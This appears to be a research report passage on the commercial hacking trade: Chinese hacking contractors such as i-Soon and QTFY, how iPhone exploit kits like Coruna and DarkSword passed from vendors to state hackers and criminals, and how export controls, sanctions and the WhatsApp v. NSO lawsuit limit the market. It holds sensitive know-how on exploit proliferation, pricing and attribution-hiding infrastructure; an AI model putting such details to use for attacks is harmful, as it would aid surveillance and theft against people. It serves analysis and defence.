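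The files are almost certainly genuine. Recorded Future's *Attributing i-SOON* (2024) matched them to servers and malware that the company was already tracking, and two i-Soon employees' interviews with the Associated Press support the same conclusion. But the leaker may have left files out or altered them, as a speaker at OSSIR (2024), a French association of security professionals, warned. The speaker added that i-Soon's sales documents "may not be truthful to begin with".

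### What i-Soon sold

i-Soon's customers were police forces under the Ministry of Public Security, intelligence units under the Ministry of State Security, and the military. It competed for their contracts much as any small supplier would. SentinelOne's *Unmasking I-Soon* describes a pitch for work in Xinjiang, the region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. As proof of its experience, i-Soon listed counterterrorism centres that it had hacked in Pakistan and Afghanistan.

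Customers could buy stolen mailboxes from i-Soon, tools to steal them, or hacking lessons. Its brochures offer software for controlling computers and phones remotely, and a device disguised as a power bank that sends data from the victim's network to the hackers. Another product took over Twitter accounts. American prosecutors say it didn't need the victim's password, bypassed two-step login checks, and could post and delete tweets from the stolen account. i-Soon also taught police officers to hack on their own.

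Recorded Future found victims in at least 22 countries, most often governments, telephone companies and universities. The hackers apparently copied call records from several telephone companies, which would help an agency work out where people were and whom they spoke to. Some of the foreign hacking was for police clients, who also asked for the kind of attack on a foreign ministry that analysts might have attributed to an intelligence agency. Dakota Cary, a China analyst at SentinelOne, said in an Associated Press story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) that many of the foreign targets make sense as part of China's domestic security, such as its monitoring of Tibetans and Uyghurs.

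Kang and Soo write in *Behind the doors of a Chinese hacking company* that China's security agencies outsource hacking to cut costs and extend their reach, and that the contractors cut corners. The company's staff were ordinary workers who complained about low pay, gambled over mahjong in the office and hoped for jobs at larger companies.

### What the agencies paid

In March 2025, American prosecutors unsealed charges against eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers. None of the ten was in custody, so no court has tested the claims. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims*, i-Soon worked for at least 43 police and intelligence bureaus between about 2016 and 2023 and charged them roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each mailbox it broke into. The top price is about one percent of what NSO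 charged for its basic Pegasus system and nearly four times what BellTroX asked for a priority target.

Larger thefts did not necessarily bring in more money. SentinelOne found a price list showing that i-Soon earned $55,000 for data from Vietnam's economy ministry and less for data from other ministries.

Prosecutors say i-Soon took in tens of millions of dollars and at times had more than 100 employees. If it earned that money over the eight years covered by the indictment, its revenue averaged between $2.5 million and $11 million a year. A year of the whole company's work would have cost a government roughly as much as one phone-spyware system.

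The alleged victims include the US Defense Intelligence Agency, the Commerce Department, two New York newspapers, an American research university and the foreign ministries of Taiwan, India, South Korea and Indonesia. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington suggested that the charges were a "smear" (Fortune, 2025).

### Hacking first and selling afterwards

i-Soon did not always wait for an order. Prosecutors say it sometimes hacked on its own initiative, then sold the stolen data to different bureaus, or tried to. This makes business sense for a company with 43 possible buyers, since data that one bureau doesn't want may interest another. Control over the staff was also loose. In one leaked chat, an employee had broken into a university that was not on the target list, and a supervisor brushed it off as an accident.

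Freelancers work on speculation too. Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, whom prosecutors charged at the same time, allegedly sold stolen American data to the Chinese government for years. The FBI's *Beijing Leveraging Freelance Hackers and Information Security Companies to Compromise Computer Networks* quotes Yin telling an associate in 2013 that he wanted to "break into a big target". He hoped to buy a car with the proceeds. At least once, he gave stolen data to Zhou, who found a buyer with the help of an i-Soon employee. Their alleged victims included American technology companies.

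In that sale, Yin may not have known who the buyer would be when he broke in. A hack-for-hire firm such as BellTroX usually starts with a client who wants something from a particular person, whereas Yin started with the data and relied on Zhou's contacts to sell it.

### QTFY and other contractors

The most detailed recent account of a contractor is of Nanjing Xinjiuwei, a company founded in 2018 whose hackers call themselves QTFY. On 26 August 2026, American authorities seized the web domains behind two of its products, QScan and QTRouter (U.S. Department of Justice, *Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms*, 2026). QScan searched the internet for vulnerable systems and attacked them, and QTRouter hid where the attacks came from.

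*China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, NSA and CNMF, 2026), an advisory from the same day, reports that some of the company's hackers are former soldiers who use their army contacts to win contracts and subcontracts. They also buy and sell exploits and access to already hacked networks on Chinese freelance markets. Greig (2026) reports in *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* that QTFY also had customers outside the Chinese government, according to the FBI, which did not identify them.

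Contractors share customers as well as goods. One intelligence unit that did business with Nanjing Xinjiuwei also signed two contracts with i-Soon in 2019. Another such unit had dealt with Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie, a company that the American agencies associate with Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that broke into telephone companies in the United States and elsewhere. In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned a different Sichuan company, Juxinhe, over those break-ins. Private firms therefore seem to have taken part in both cheap email thefts and one of the most serious Chinese espionage campaigns on record.

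Integrity Technology Group is more established than i-Soon and is listed on the Shanghai Stock Exchange. The FBI and agencies in six other countries accused hackers tied to it of stealing email from governments, police forces, hospitals and religious institutions in Southeast Asia. The Hacker News' *FBI Says China-Linked Hackers Ran Portal Giving Third Parties Access* (2026) reports that the hackers also ran a web portal where third parties could read the stolen messages. The agencies did not name the third parties, who may be the company's government clients. In January 2025 Integrity told the stock exchange that earlier American accusations had no factual basis. But a former FBI director said its chairman had publicly admitted to years of collecting intelligence for Chinese security agencies.

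Leaks since i-Soon's provide similar evidence. In November 2025, for example, leaked files from Knownsec, a large Beijing security company, reportedly exposed hacking tools and lists of foreign targets.

Russia uses contractors too. In March 2023 a group of news organisations, including the Guardian and Der Spiegel, published leaked files from NTC Vulkan, a Moscow company that wrote software for Russian military intelligence and other agencies. One of its projects, Scan-V, would search the internet for weaknesses and store the results for later attacks, much as QScan did. The files are evidence of what Russian agencies ordered, but the journalists could not confirm that the agencies had used the systems.

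### Do contractors make a state more capable?

Contractors most clearly help the weaker parts of a government. A provincial police bureau is unlikely to have a team that can break into a foreign ministry, but it could hire i-Soon to get the ministry's email for $50,000. The Chinese state as a whole could already break into foreign ministries, but contractors made that ability available to dozens of bureaus that may not have had it.

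Hacking contractors also add volume. On one day in 2024, QScan processed more than two million scanning and attack tasks, using a library of over 200 exploits. Uren (2026) explains in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* that QTFY kept nearly a decade of scan results, so when a new flaw in a product emerged, QTFY's hackers could look up who used that product and attack quickly. In May 2024 they used a flaw in Check Point's network security equipment to steal data from more than 300 organisations, including American defence contractors, banks and universities.

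It is harder to show that contractors add skill. i-Soon advertised a "zero-day vulnerability arsenal", but HarfangLab's *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon’s commercial offering* concludes that it had trouble finding malware and relied mostly on crude methods such as phishing. The leak contained no source code, so outsiders could not test the products. HarfangLab found that i-Soon had still broken into a great many strategic targets over ten years. Its main difficulty was processing everything it stole, and it sold software that used AI to sort the documents. Its limited skill apparently did not hold it back, because so many important organisations were easy to break into.

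QTFY's record is similarly mixed. Of the 23 incidents the American agencies list as a sample of its activity, eight are failed attempts to break into networks, including those of the US Senate and a children's hospital. But in September 2024 QTFY used zero-days in software from the company Ivanti against three Energy Department laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. The agencies don't explain where QTFY got the zero-days. It may have found them, bought them on the freelance market or received them from the state. Nanjing Xinjiuwei did business with a branch of a Chinese government testing centre that, as of 2021, was passing vulnerabilities to the Ministry of State Security before publishing them. If the ministry shares such vulnerabilities with its contractors, some of their apparent skill comes from the state.

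Contractors make it harder to tell who is behind an attack. Networks of hijacked routers and cameras, like those that QTFY built, let hackers appear to connect from an ordinary home in the victim's country. Uren points out that one such network, which the US government attributed to Integrity, ran for more than four years before the FBI disrupted it in September 2024. Contractors also sell one another's malware. i-Soon very probably sold access to ShadowPad, a program for secretly controlling computers. Recorded Future has seen more than thirteen Chinese groups use ShadowPad, so finding it on a network does little to identify the attacker.

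However, a company with poor security can also expose its client. One of i-Soon's web addresses contained the company's name and shared servers with sites that its hackers used for phishing, which helped Recorded Future connect three apparently separate hacking groups to the firm. QTFY hard-coded domain names into both of its products, so both stopped working when the FBI seized those domains. An agency's own hackers might have made the same mistakes, but the agency would probably have had more control over them. The Chinese government has still denied involvement after such exposures, but its denials convince fewer people once the contracts and chat logs are public.

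Exposure has not ended the business. Recorded Future saw two of the i-Soon groups setting up new servers within about a month of the leak. Uren reports that another Chinese network of hijacked devices has more than doubled in size since the FBI disrupted its sister network in late 2023.

### When nobody ordered the attack

Hackers who work on speculation don't need a government's order, only the belief that some agency will pay for what they steal. An AI lab could overlook them if it plans its security only around governments that want its secrets enough to order an attack. These hackers have reason to think agencies would pay for AI secrets. *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026) reports that groups working for the Chinese government have allegedly targeted AI companies.

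Suppose a contractor's scanner finds that a lab, or one of its suppliers, hasn't fixed a known flaw in its remote-access equipment. The contractor breaks in and discovers whose network it is. It could then offer a few mailboxes to a police bureau and access to the network to an intelligence agency. If the agency buys that access, the lab has a highly skilled attacker inside its network, even though the break-in took little skill and no government had asked for it.

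A contractor's past targets are also a poor guide to its future ones, SentinelOne concludes, because contractors compete for small jobs from many agencies. A group that targeted Tibetan exiles last year may target a chip company this year if a different agency is paying, so a lab can't learn much from a contractor's history.

Hackers who choose their own victims tend to choose easy ones. The agencies that investigated Integrity thought its hackers' use of free, widely available tools suggested they were looking for more vulnerable targets. Installing security fixes quickly should therefore protect a lab better against this kind of attack than against an agency determined to get into that lab. It protects the lab's secrets less if a law firm or supplier that holds copies of them is slower to install fixes.

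A hacker who steals data on speculation also has to find a buyer and offer something the buyer will recognise as valuable. Mailboxes are easy to copy and price, and i-Soon had a going rate for them. A hacker without training in AI might miss the one email that explains a new technique, but the buyer of the whole mailbox could find it. None of the investigators in these cases has described a sale of data from an AI lab, so it is unknown whether such sales happen, or how often.

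## How do vendors' exploits reach spies and criminals who never bought them?

Anyone who gets a working copy of an exploit can use it on devices that still have the flaw, and the company that wrote it may never find out. There are five main ways for a copy to spread:

- An employee steals it, as Peter Williams did at Trenchant.
- A broker or an earlier buyer resells it. The price presumably drops once a fix is out, so people who could never afford a zero-day may be able to pay.
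- Somebody captures it. An attack has to send the exploit to the victim's device, and the victim, an investigator or another hacker may be able to save a copy.
- Somebody rebuilds it. A fix gives away roughly where the flaw was, and researchers often publish the details.
- One supplier sells it to several customers, with no leak at all.

Outsiders can usually tell that two groups are using the same code, but seldom how the second group got it.

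### Exploits that matched Intellexa's and NSO's

In November 2023, attackers hid code on the websites of Mongolia's cabinet and foreign ministry that attacked visitors' iPhones. Google analyst Lecigne (2024), in *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits*, attributes the campaign with moderate confidence to APT29, a hacking group backed by the Russian government. The exploit triggered the same flaw in exactly the same way as one that the spyware vendor Intellexa had used two months earlier, and the two shared supporting tools. Lecigne took this as a strong sign that the same people had written or supplied both.

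The attackers returned to the foreign ministry's site in July 2024 with an attack on Chrome for Android that began with a flaw Google had caught NSO exploiting as a zero-day in May. This time their code was similar to the vendor's but not identical. It worked only on Chrome versions 121 to 123, while NSO's worked on 107 to 124. These differences fit copying better than a purchase, but Lecigne doesn't know how the attackers got either exploit.

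Both attacks worked only on devices that hadn't installed an available fix. The attackers stole less data than a full implant would. They took browser cookies, including those that keep people logged in to sites such as Gmail, LinkedIn and GitHub. On iPhones, this required only one browser exploit, so a spy service can benefit from a single part of a vendor's exploit chain.

### Coruna

Coruna is an exploit kit, a package of exploit chains with code that picks the right one for each visiting device. Google's *Coruna* (2026), published on 3 March, tracks the kit across three users. Google first captured parts of it in February 2025, when a customer of an unnamed surveillance vendor was using it.

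That summer, the kit appeared on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including sites for local shops and sellers of industrial equipment. A suspected Russian espionage group, which Google calls UNC6353, used it to attack selected iPhone users in one area.

At the end of 2025, Google found the same kit on a very large number of fake Chinese websites, mostly about finance. The group behind them operated from China and was motivated by money. One site posed as a cryptocurrency exchange and urged visitors to come back on an iPhone. The sites attacked vulnerable iPhones anywhere in the world.

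The kit contains 23 exploits that form five complete chains and cover iOS versions from 13.0 (September 2019) to 17.2.1 (December 2023). The victim only has to open a malicious web page. Five of the exploits take over the part of the browser that draws web pages, each on a different range of iOS versions. The other 18 get past the phone's remaining protections, including the browser's sandbox, and take over the kernel.

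Google learned the kit's name because the criminals had mistakenly installed the developers' test version on one site, and that version still contained the internal names of all the exploits. The developers had documented their work thoroughly, in what Google judged to be native English.

The criminals' implant was very different. Its log messages were in Chinese, and Google thought a language model might have written some of its comments. It searched the victim's pictures for QR codes and their notes for phrases such as "backup phrase", and most of its add-on modules stole from cryptocurrency wallet apps. The criminals apparently didn't need to understand the exploits to attach their own implant to them.

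### Who built Coruna?

Google did not name the developer or the surveillance vendor. It said it was unclear how the exploits passed between the three users, but thought their spread suggested an active market in "second hand" zero-day exploits.

iVerify, a company that sells phone security software, had been tracking the kit independently and went further. iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) concludes that a state almost certainly built it, "very likely the United States", and that somebody then leaked or stole it and resold it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that iVerify saw similarities to earlier tools from hackers affiliated with the US government.

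The best technical evidence about Coruna's origin comes from Kaspersky, a Russian security company. In 2023 it discovered a spying campaign, Operation Triangulation, on iPhones connected to its own office Wi-Fi. Coruna exploits two of the flaws used in that campaign. Kaspersky also compared the exploits' code, because the shared flaws alone would be weak evidence of a common origin. Details of the flaws were public, and other researchers had already written their own exploits for them.

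Kaspersky's *Coruna* reports that one of the kit's kernel exploits is an updated version of the one used in Triangulation, and that the kit's other kernel exploits share its code. Kaspersky (2026) is confident that the same author wrote the kernel exploits in both. The code also checks for iOS 17.2, which dates its last major update to about December 2023. This is good evidence that one team built the kit over several years, rather than a criminal assembling it from parts, though it doesn't identify the author.

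Some researchers suspect the team was at Trenchant, the L3Harris unit that Williams ran. Google did not make this link. The circumstances fit, because Trenchant sold exploits to the United States, and Williams was selling its code to a Russian broker before and after a Russian group began using Coruna. But the evidence has gaps. Prosecutors counted at least eight stolen components, whereas Coruna is a matching set of 23 exploits. Coruna's first known user was also a surveillance vendor's customer, not the Russian group. If Williams was the source, the broker must have supplied that vendor too, directly or through someone else.

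### DarkSword

DarkSword works on newer phones than Coruna does, and more groups were using it when it came to light. Google's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (18 March 2026) describes an exploit chain that uses six flaws, three of them zero-days, and works on iOS 18.4 to 18.7.

Google first saw DarkSword in early November 2025, on a Snapchat-themed website aimed at people in Saudi Arabia. Later that month, Google saw it used in an attack in Turkey connected with PARS Defense, a Turkish spyware vendor, and in January 2026 another PARS customer used it in Malaysia. UNC6353, the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna, was attacking Ukrainians with DarkSword by December 2025.

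These users probably had a common supplier. They installed different implants but loaded the exploits with nearly the same code. UNC6353 had left a comment beside one line, in Russian, saying "if uid is still needed, just install it", so its hackers were apparently working with code they hadn't written and didn't fully understand. The loader used in Saudi Arabia had errors that the others lacked. Google suggests this group may have received an update first, before the developers fixed the errors. If so, the developers were supporting several buyers at once.

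iClarified's *Hackers Leak 'DarkSword' iPhone Exploit Used in Real Attacks* (2026) reported on 23 March, five days after Google's publication, that DarkSword's code was freely available on GitHub. Pazukhin and Avraham point out in *Three lessons from DarkSword* (2026) that the full source code of such a kit is almost never available outside governments and spyware vendors.

The public copy probably came from the attacks on Ukraine. Censys' *What Is DarkSword?* (2026) describes Russian comments carried over from the leaked code and shows a file that loads the exploits from a domain Google had linked to UNC6353. DarkSword is written entirely in JavaScript, which browsers receive as text, so a visitor to an infected site could have saved the code. PARS Defense made this harder by encrypting the exploits on their way to each phone. Google did not report UNC6353 doing the same.

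By July 2026, Censys, a company that scans the internet, had found at least seven and probably eight unrelated operators running the leaked kit. At the end of that month, it counted 180 websites and other web addresses connected with DarkSword, which it considers a minimum. In an earlier scan of 100 such addresses, the files that steal saved passwords and iCloud data were identical, and the kit varied mostly in the code that selects and runs the right exploit for each iOS version. One server in Singapore had control panels for both DarkSword and Coruna.

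### How fast the exploits spread

| Exploit | First seen | Next known user | Wider spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellexa's iPhone exploit | September 2023 | Suspected APT29, about 2 months later | None reported |
| NSO's Chrome exploit | May 2024 | Suspected APT29, about 2 months later | None reported |
| Coruna | February 2025 | Suspected Russian group, 4–6 months later | Criminals, about 10 months after the first sighting |
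| DarkSword | Early November 2025 | PARS Defense customer, within weeks | On GitHub, about 4½ months after the first sighting |

These are the dates when somebody detected each exploit, and a group may have had it for months before that. Coruna was already old when Google first saw it. Apple had fixed the browser flaw behind its newest chain in iOS 17.3, on 22 January 2024, about a year before Google's first sighting and nearly two years before Coruna turned up on the criminals' websites.

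So the criminals could infect only people who were far behind on updates. Some of the other flaws Coruna exploited remained in iOS 17.3, but the attackers couldn't use them without a way into the browser. The kit also stopped if the user was browsing privately or had turned on Lockdown Mode, an optional iPhone setting that switches off features often used to deliver spyware.

Many more people were exposed to DarkSword. CyberScoop's *DarkSword’s GitHub leak threatens to turn elite iPhone hacking into a tool* reports that up to a quarter of all iPhones were still running iOS 18 when the code leaked. Fewer were at risk, because iOS 18.7.3 had fixed five of the six flaws, but the number may still have been in the hundreds of millions. Rocky Cole, a co-founder of iVerify, told CyberScoop that some people were avoiding iOS 26 because they disliked its new look or distrusted its AI features.

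### The attacks of autumn 2026

Months after the fixes, hackers were still finding enough outdated iPhones to make both kits worth using. *Mobile malware warning from Ukrainian researchers includes iPhone exploit kit* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Ukrainian government report from September on attackers who delivered DarkSword through hacked news and government websites. The kit can copy the targeted data within minutes and then remove its traces.

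Others have been adding to the leaked code. *New DarkSword iPhone Variant Steals Keychain, Wallet Data* (Jungco, 2026) describes a version that can accept remote commands, unlike the implant used in the Ukrainian attacks. *Code Analysis Finds DarkSword-PROV2 Paths in Two iOS Ranges* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a version that can also exploit iOS 26.0 and 26.1. Apple had already fixed DarkSword's browser flaw in iOS 26.2, so this version probably extends the kit to more phones running outdated software, not to up-to-date ones.

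Attackers have also reached far more people by hijacking scripts that other organisations run on their websites, so avoiding suspicious websites is little protection. On 16 November, they hijacked scripts from Optimizely. The Hacker News' *Hijacked Optimizely Scripts Served Card Skimmer and iOS Exploit Kits* (2026) reports 178 affected organisations, including CNN, the BBC and Zoom. The exploit kits were again Coruna and DarkSword. The Hacker News' *APT29-Linked Hackers Hijack Web Analytics Script to Deliver iOS and Android Exploits* (2026) reports that hackers connected with APT29 used a similar method that month with a script from Plerdy, a web analytics service.

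MoldyRoost, the criminal advertising campaign that Confiant uncovered, also used both kits. In *MoldyRoost*, Roshan and Stein (2026) connect it to more than 480 web domains between May and November and to targets in over 47 countries. For each stolen wallet, the campaign's software recorded which advertising channel had brought in the victim. By December the problem was large enough that WhatsApp said it would require people on vulnerable iOS versions to update, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026).

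### Have criminals got the newest exploits too?

Cole has called Coruna mobile security's "EternalBlue moment", after a Windows exploit that leaked from the NSA and that the WannaCry ransomware used in 2017. The comparison is fair if iVerify is right about who built Coruna. It fits less well with how the attacks spread, because WannaCry moved between computers by itself, while Coruna's victims had to open a web page. Cole told CyberScoop there was a fear that somebody could make Coruna spread by text message through each victim's contacts, but none of the known attacks has done this.

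All the chains known to have reached criminals are of this web-based kind, and the documented victims were running outdated software. No researcher has publicly shown criminals using a current zero-click chain that arrives in a message, as FORCEDENTRY did. Vendors have good reasons to keep better control of those. They can send such an exploit to a few chosen people through their own servers, whereas a kit on a public website may be available to anyone who visits. Mass theft would also be a poor use of a multimillion-dollar zero-day, since attacking thousands of people makes it likely that someone will catch the exploit and Apple will fix the flaw, while a criminal loses little if an old exploit stops working. Still, researchers rarely catch zero-click exploits, so a few criminals could be using them unnoticed.

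DarkSword is a reason not to rely on this pattern. Its users included a spyware vendor and suspected state hackers, and they had it while some of the flaws it exploited were still zero-days. So whoever supplied it was willing to sell fairly current exploits to very different buyers. iVerify believes that about half a dozen kits for hacking iPhones are circulating on the second-hand market at any time, but it has an interest in selling protection against them and doesn't list the kits.

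MoldyRoost may already have something newer than DarkSword. Roshan and Stein found a leaked file that matches each iPhone to one of four kits. One kit, GhostWave, is meant for phones already protected against DarkSword, and the file refers to an exploit for iOS 26.3. That version was out by March 2026 and fixes all six flaws that DarkSword exploits. The leak did not include the iOS 26.3 exploit itself, so it is unknown whether it works or even exists.

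## How far do laws, courts and sanctions limit who can buy?

No single rule covers the whole trade. Most legal restraints apply to the companies that sell working spyware and the governments that buy it, because laws can't undo the leak of an exploit.

| Restraint | What it does | Whom it binds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Make vendors ask their government before selling abroad | Vendors in countries that require a licence | Whom the customer spies on |
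| US Entity List | Blocks most exports of American technology to a listed vendor | Suppliers of that technology | Investing in the vendor or buying from it |
| 2023 US executive order | Stops federal agencies from using risky commercial spyware | US federal agencies | Other governments, and products that pass a review |
| US Treasury sanctions | Freeze property and forbid most business | Americans, and in practice most banks | People and companies not on the list |
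| US visa bans | Keep people out of the United States | People involved in misuse, and close relatives | Doing business elsewhere |
| Pall Mall code | Asks governments to control how they buy and use hacking tools | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Whether governments comply |

### Export licences

Israel's export controls matter most because so many vendors started there. After the Pegasus scandal, Israel shortened its list of approved customers, reportedly from 102 to 37. Licensing lets Israel choose which governments get the spyware but gives it little control over whose phones they infect.

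European Union countries also license spyware exports, and each government makes its own decisions. In 2022 the Greek government admitted that it had let Intellexa sell Predator to Madagascar.

Export law can still put a vendor out of business. German prosecutors investigated the makers of FinFisher over unlicensed exports to Turkey and searched their offices in 2020. The companies filed for insolvency in 2022, and prosecutors charged four former managers in 2023.

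### American restrictions

The United States added Intellexa and Cytrox to the Entity List in July 2023, almost two years after NSO and Candiru. Because the list restricts exports but not ownership, American investors could later buy into both NSO and Candiru. Being listed still seems to hurt NSO. CyberScoop's *NSO Group argues WhatsApp injunction threatens existence, future U.S. government work* reports that the second Trump administration rejected NSO's attempt to get off the list. In May 2026 the digital rights group Access Now said removal was still NSO's main goal.

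President Biden's executive order of March 2023 bars federal agencies from operationally using commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the US government or a significant risk of abuse by foreign governments. Agencies may still buy such products to test them. Within weeks of ICE's $2 million contract with Paragon, the White House paused the work for a review under the order. ICE lifted the pause in August 2025, so the order delayed the contract by most of a year but didn't prevent it.

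The Treasury first sanctioned people over commercial spyware in March 2024, when it listed Intellexa's founder Tal Dilian, his associate Sara Hamou and five companies. It added five people and another company that September. On 30 December 2025 it removed three people, including Hamou, because, an official said, they had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa. Eight weeks later, a Greek court convicted Hamou for earlier conduct, which doesn't contradict the official's explanation. But a company linked to her held shares in Discover-Tech, the firm that delivered Candiru's spyware through advertisements, which suggests that people who leave one vendor may still be involved in the spyware trade.

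In February 2024 the State Department announced visa bans for people who misuse commercial spyware or profit from its misuse, and for their spouses and children. By April it had begun applying the bans to 13 people, whom it did not name. Without the names, the effect is nearly impossible to measure, though a ban would presumably bother an executive who wanted American customers or investors.

### The Pall Mall code

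In April 2025 more than twenty states backed a code of practice under the Pall Mall Process, the British and French effort to limit commercial hacking. Under the code, governments should set rules for buying and using hacking tools, oversee the agencies that use them and help victims. Greece, Hungary and Italy are among its supporters, though victims in all three have struggled to find out who spied on them or why. Taking part is also good publicity, and Access Now accuses NSO of misleadingly claiming to be a participant.

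### WhatsApp v. NSO

A private lawsuit against NSO has forced more information out of a vendor than any of these government measures. The suit arose from an attack in May 2019 on about 1,400 devices, through a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motions for Summary Judgment, Motion for Sanctions* (2024) explains that NSO reverse-engineered WhatsApp's app and built an altered version, which customers used to send the exploit through WhatsApp's own servers. Before infecting a phone, the altered app exchanged messages with it to learn its exact operating system and memory layout. The phone's replies also passed through WhatsApp's servers, a fact that later decided a central argument in the case.

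WhatsApp and Meta sued NSO in October 2019. NSO first claimed that it shared the legal immunity of the foreign governments it worked for. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group lawsuit re hacking WhatsApp users* records that a district judge rejected this claim in July 2020 and an appeals court did so in November 2021. The Supreme Court declined to hear the claim in January 2023, so resolving it took more than three years.

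NSO then argued that it hadn't broken into WhatsApp, because its messages had passed through the servers like anyone else's and any stolen information had come from the victims' phones. Judge Phyllis Hamilton didn't have to decide whether the federal anti-hacking law allows that distinction, because the details of each phone had reached NSO through WhatsApp's servers. NSO also said that its clients operated Pegasus, but the law covers people who conspire with the hacker. On 20 December 2024, Hamilton found NSO liable under the federal law and its Californian equivalent, and for breaking WhatsApp's terms of service.

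NSO had resisted handing over Pegasus's code, citing Israeli restrictions. It eventually offered some of the code, but only for Israeli citizens to view in Israel. Hamilton called that "simply impracticable". As a penalty, she treated NSO's use of WhatsApp's Californian servers as deliberate, which helped establish that a Californian court could hear the case.

In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 for its losses and $167,254,000 in punitive damages against NSO. Judge Hamilton of the US District Court for the Northern District of California cut the punitive damages to $4,002,471, nine times the losses, in her *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (2025). A higher multiple requires "particularly egregious" conduct, and she thought courts had seen too few cases of smartphone surveillance to say whether NSO's conduct qualified. NSO now owes about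 $4.4 million in total, less than it charged one European customer for a basic Pegasus system.

The injunction in the same order, from October 2025, could hurt NSO far more. It forbids the company to make or sell technology that interacts with WhatsApp, to reverse-engineer the app or to open accounts on it. NSO must also destroy any code that depends on WhatsApp. The company told the court that the injunction could put it out of business. NSO reads it as even stopping Pegasus from copying WhatsApp messages that are already on an infected phone.

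But the injunction doesn't bind NSO's foreign government customers, who weren't part of the lawsuit, and it covers only WhatsApp. Hamilton refused to extend it to Meta's other services because the evidence concerned only WhatsApp. NSO can keep looking for ways into phones through iMessage or a web browser without violating the order.

NSO appealed in November 2025, challenging the findings on liability, the injunction and the damages. Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal, but allowed a pause of up to 45 days so that NSO could ask the appeals court to intervene, according to Smalley's *Judge rules that NSO cannot continue to install spyware via WhatsApp*. Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026) shows that the parties were still filing arguments in mid-2026, and the appeals court does not appear to have ruled since.

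Enforcing the injunction has proved difficult. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, alleging that NSO had opened 23 new accounts and sent malicious links to users. A Meta investigator said the accounts matched patterns Meta associated with NSO, but he didn't reveal what they were. On 16 October Hamilton refused, finding that WhatsApp hadn't proved that NSO had violated the injunction. Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*, points out that she didn't find that NSO had obeyed it.

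WhatsApp had good reason to keep the patterns secret, since NSO could use them to avoid detection. In *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, Smalley (2026) quotes Natalia Krapiva of Access Now as saying that requiring such disclosures would bring "complete impunity for the spyware industry". That may be too strong, because WhatsApp won the main case. But Apple dropped its own suit against NSO in September 2024 over a similar fear, so NSO has already escaped at least one lawsuit because of this problem.

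Victims have done worse than WhatsApp in American courts. Judges dismissed three earlier suits against NSO largely because the people suing lived abroad and the hacking had little to do with the United States. Journalists at the Salvadoran newspaper El Faro persuaded an appeals court to revive one of these suits, but the district court dismissed it again on 30 September 2026. Knight Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group* reports that the journalists intend to appeal. An American company or employee attacked in the United States would probably get a case heard more easily, if they could identify the vendor.

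### The vendors' defence

Vendors argue that police need phone spyware because encrypted apps have made ordinary wiretaps much less useful. NSO also argued that the injunction would deprive the FBI and other American agencies of a tool against crime and terrorism, while its competitors would face no such limit.

The need is real, but NSO produced little evidence that Pegasus meets it responsibly. Its expert witness, Joshua Minkler, had worked on criminal investigations in Indiana and could describe the problem of encryption, but he had never seen Pegasus in use and knew of its successes only from public sources such as newspaper articles. NSO wanted the court to accept articles about criminals caught using Pegasus but ignore those about journalists hacked with it. Hamilton disregarded both. She also found no evidence that anyone had used Pegasus for law enforcement inside the United States.

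Police rarely want to reveal how they caught someone, which may explain some of the missing evidence. This secrecy also means outsiders can't tell whether abuse makes up a small part or most of what customers do. When the US government blacklisted NSO and Candiru, it said that foreign governments had used their tools against businesspeople and academics, as well as journalists, activists and officials.

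### Greece and the slower European cases

Greece has gone further than any other European country in punishing a spyware vendor's executives. On 26 February 2026, a Greek court convicted four people linked to Intellexa of illegally accessing computer systems, violating personal data and breaching the secrecy of communications. Rijtano calls this the first criminal conviction of its kind in Europe. The case took the journalist Thanasis Koukakis, a victim of Intellexa's Predator spyware, almost five years. The defendants face up to eight years in prison, but their sentences are on hold while they appeal. Nobody has identified the people who ordered the spying.

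Elsewhere the cases have moved slowly or stopped. State secrecy keeps victims in Spain and Hungary from learning who spied on them. In Italy, parliament's intelligence committee decided that the surveillance of three activists was lawful, which the activists dispute. Polish prosecutors are still investigating the use of Pegasus against Krzysztof Brejza, who was running an opposition election campaign at the time. Brejza says the attackers took 85,000 messages and that state television broadcast altered versions of some.

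In June 2023 the European Parliament asked for a fund to cover victims' legal costs and an independent laboratory to examine their phones. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliamentary inquiry behind these proposals, told Rijtano that "nothing has been done" since. National governments control both the police who buy spyware and the investigations into its misuse, so they have little reason to hurry.

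### Have the restraints worked?

Pegasus is still in use after five years on the American blacklist. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (October 2026) describes the hacking of the rector of Belgrade's university as part of a wider campaign. Earlier investigations had found that at least 14 people in Serbia, including protesters and opposition politicians, were targeted with advanced spyware in 2026. The targeting coincided with the run-up to local elections on 29 March. Apple also sent a spyware warning to Rade Bajić, who had investigated official corruption as a prosecutor.

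The record can be read as showing that the restraints have failed. Candiru and Hacking Team carried on under new names, NSO found new owners, and Intellexa kept delivering spyware after the sanctions. Britain's rough estimates of how many countries have such tools don't suggest that the market is shrinking.

Laws, courts and sanctions may have kept the trade from growing faster and more openly. FinFisher's makers collapsed. QuaDream, an Israeli company that sold iPhone spyware, reportedly closed in 2023, when Israel was approving fewer customers. NSO's default also gave investors reason to fear that one scandal could wipe out their money.

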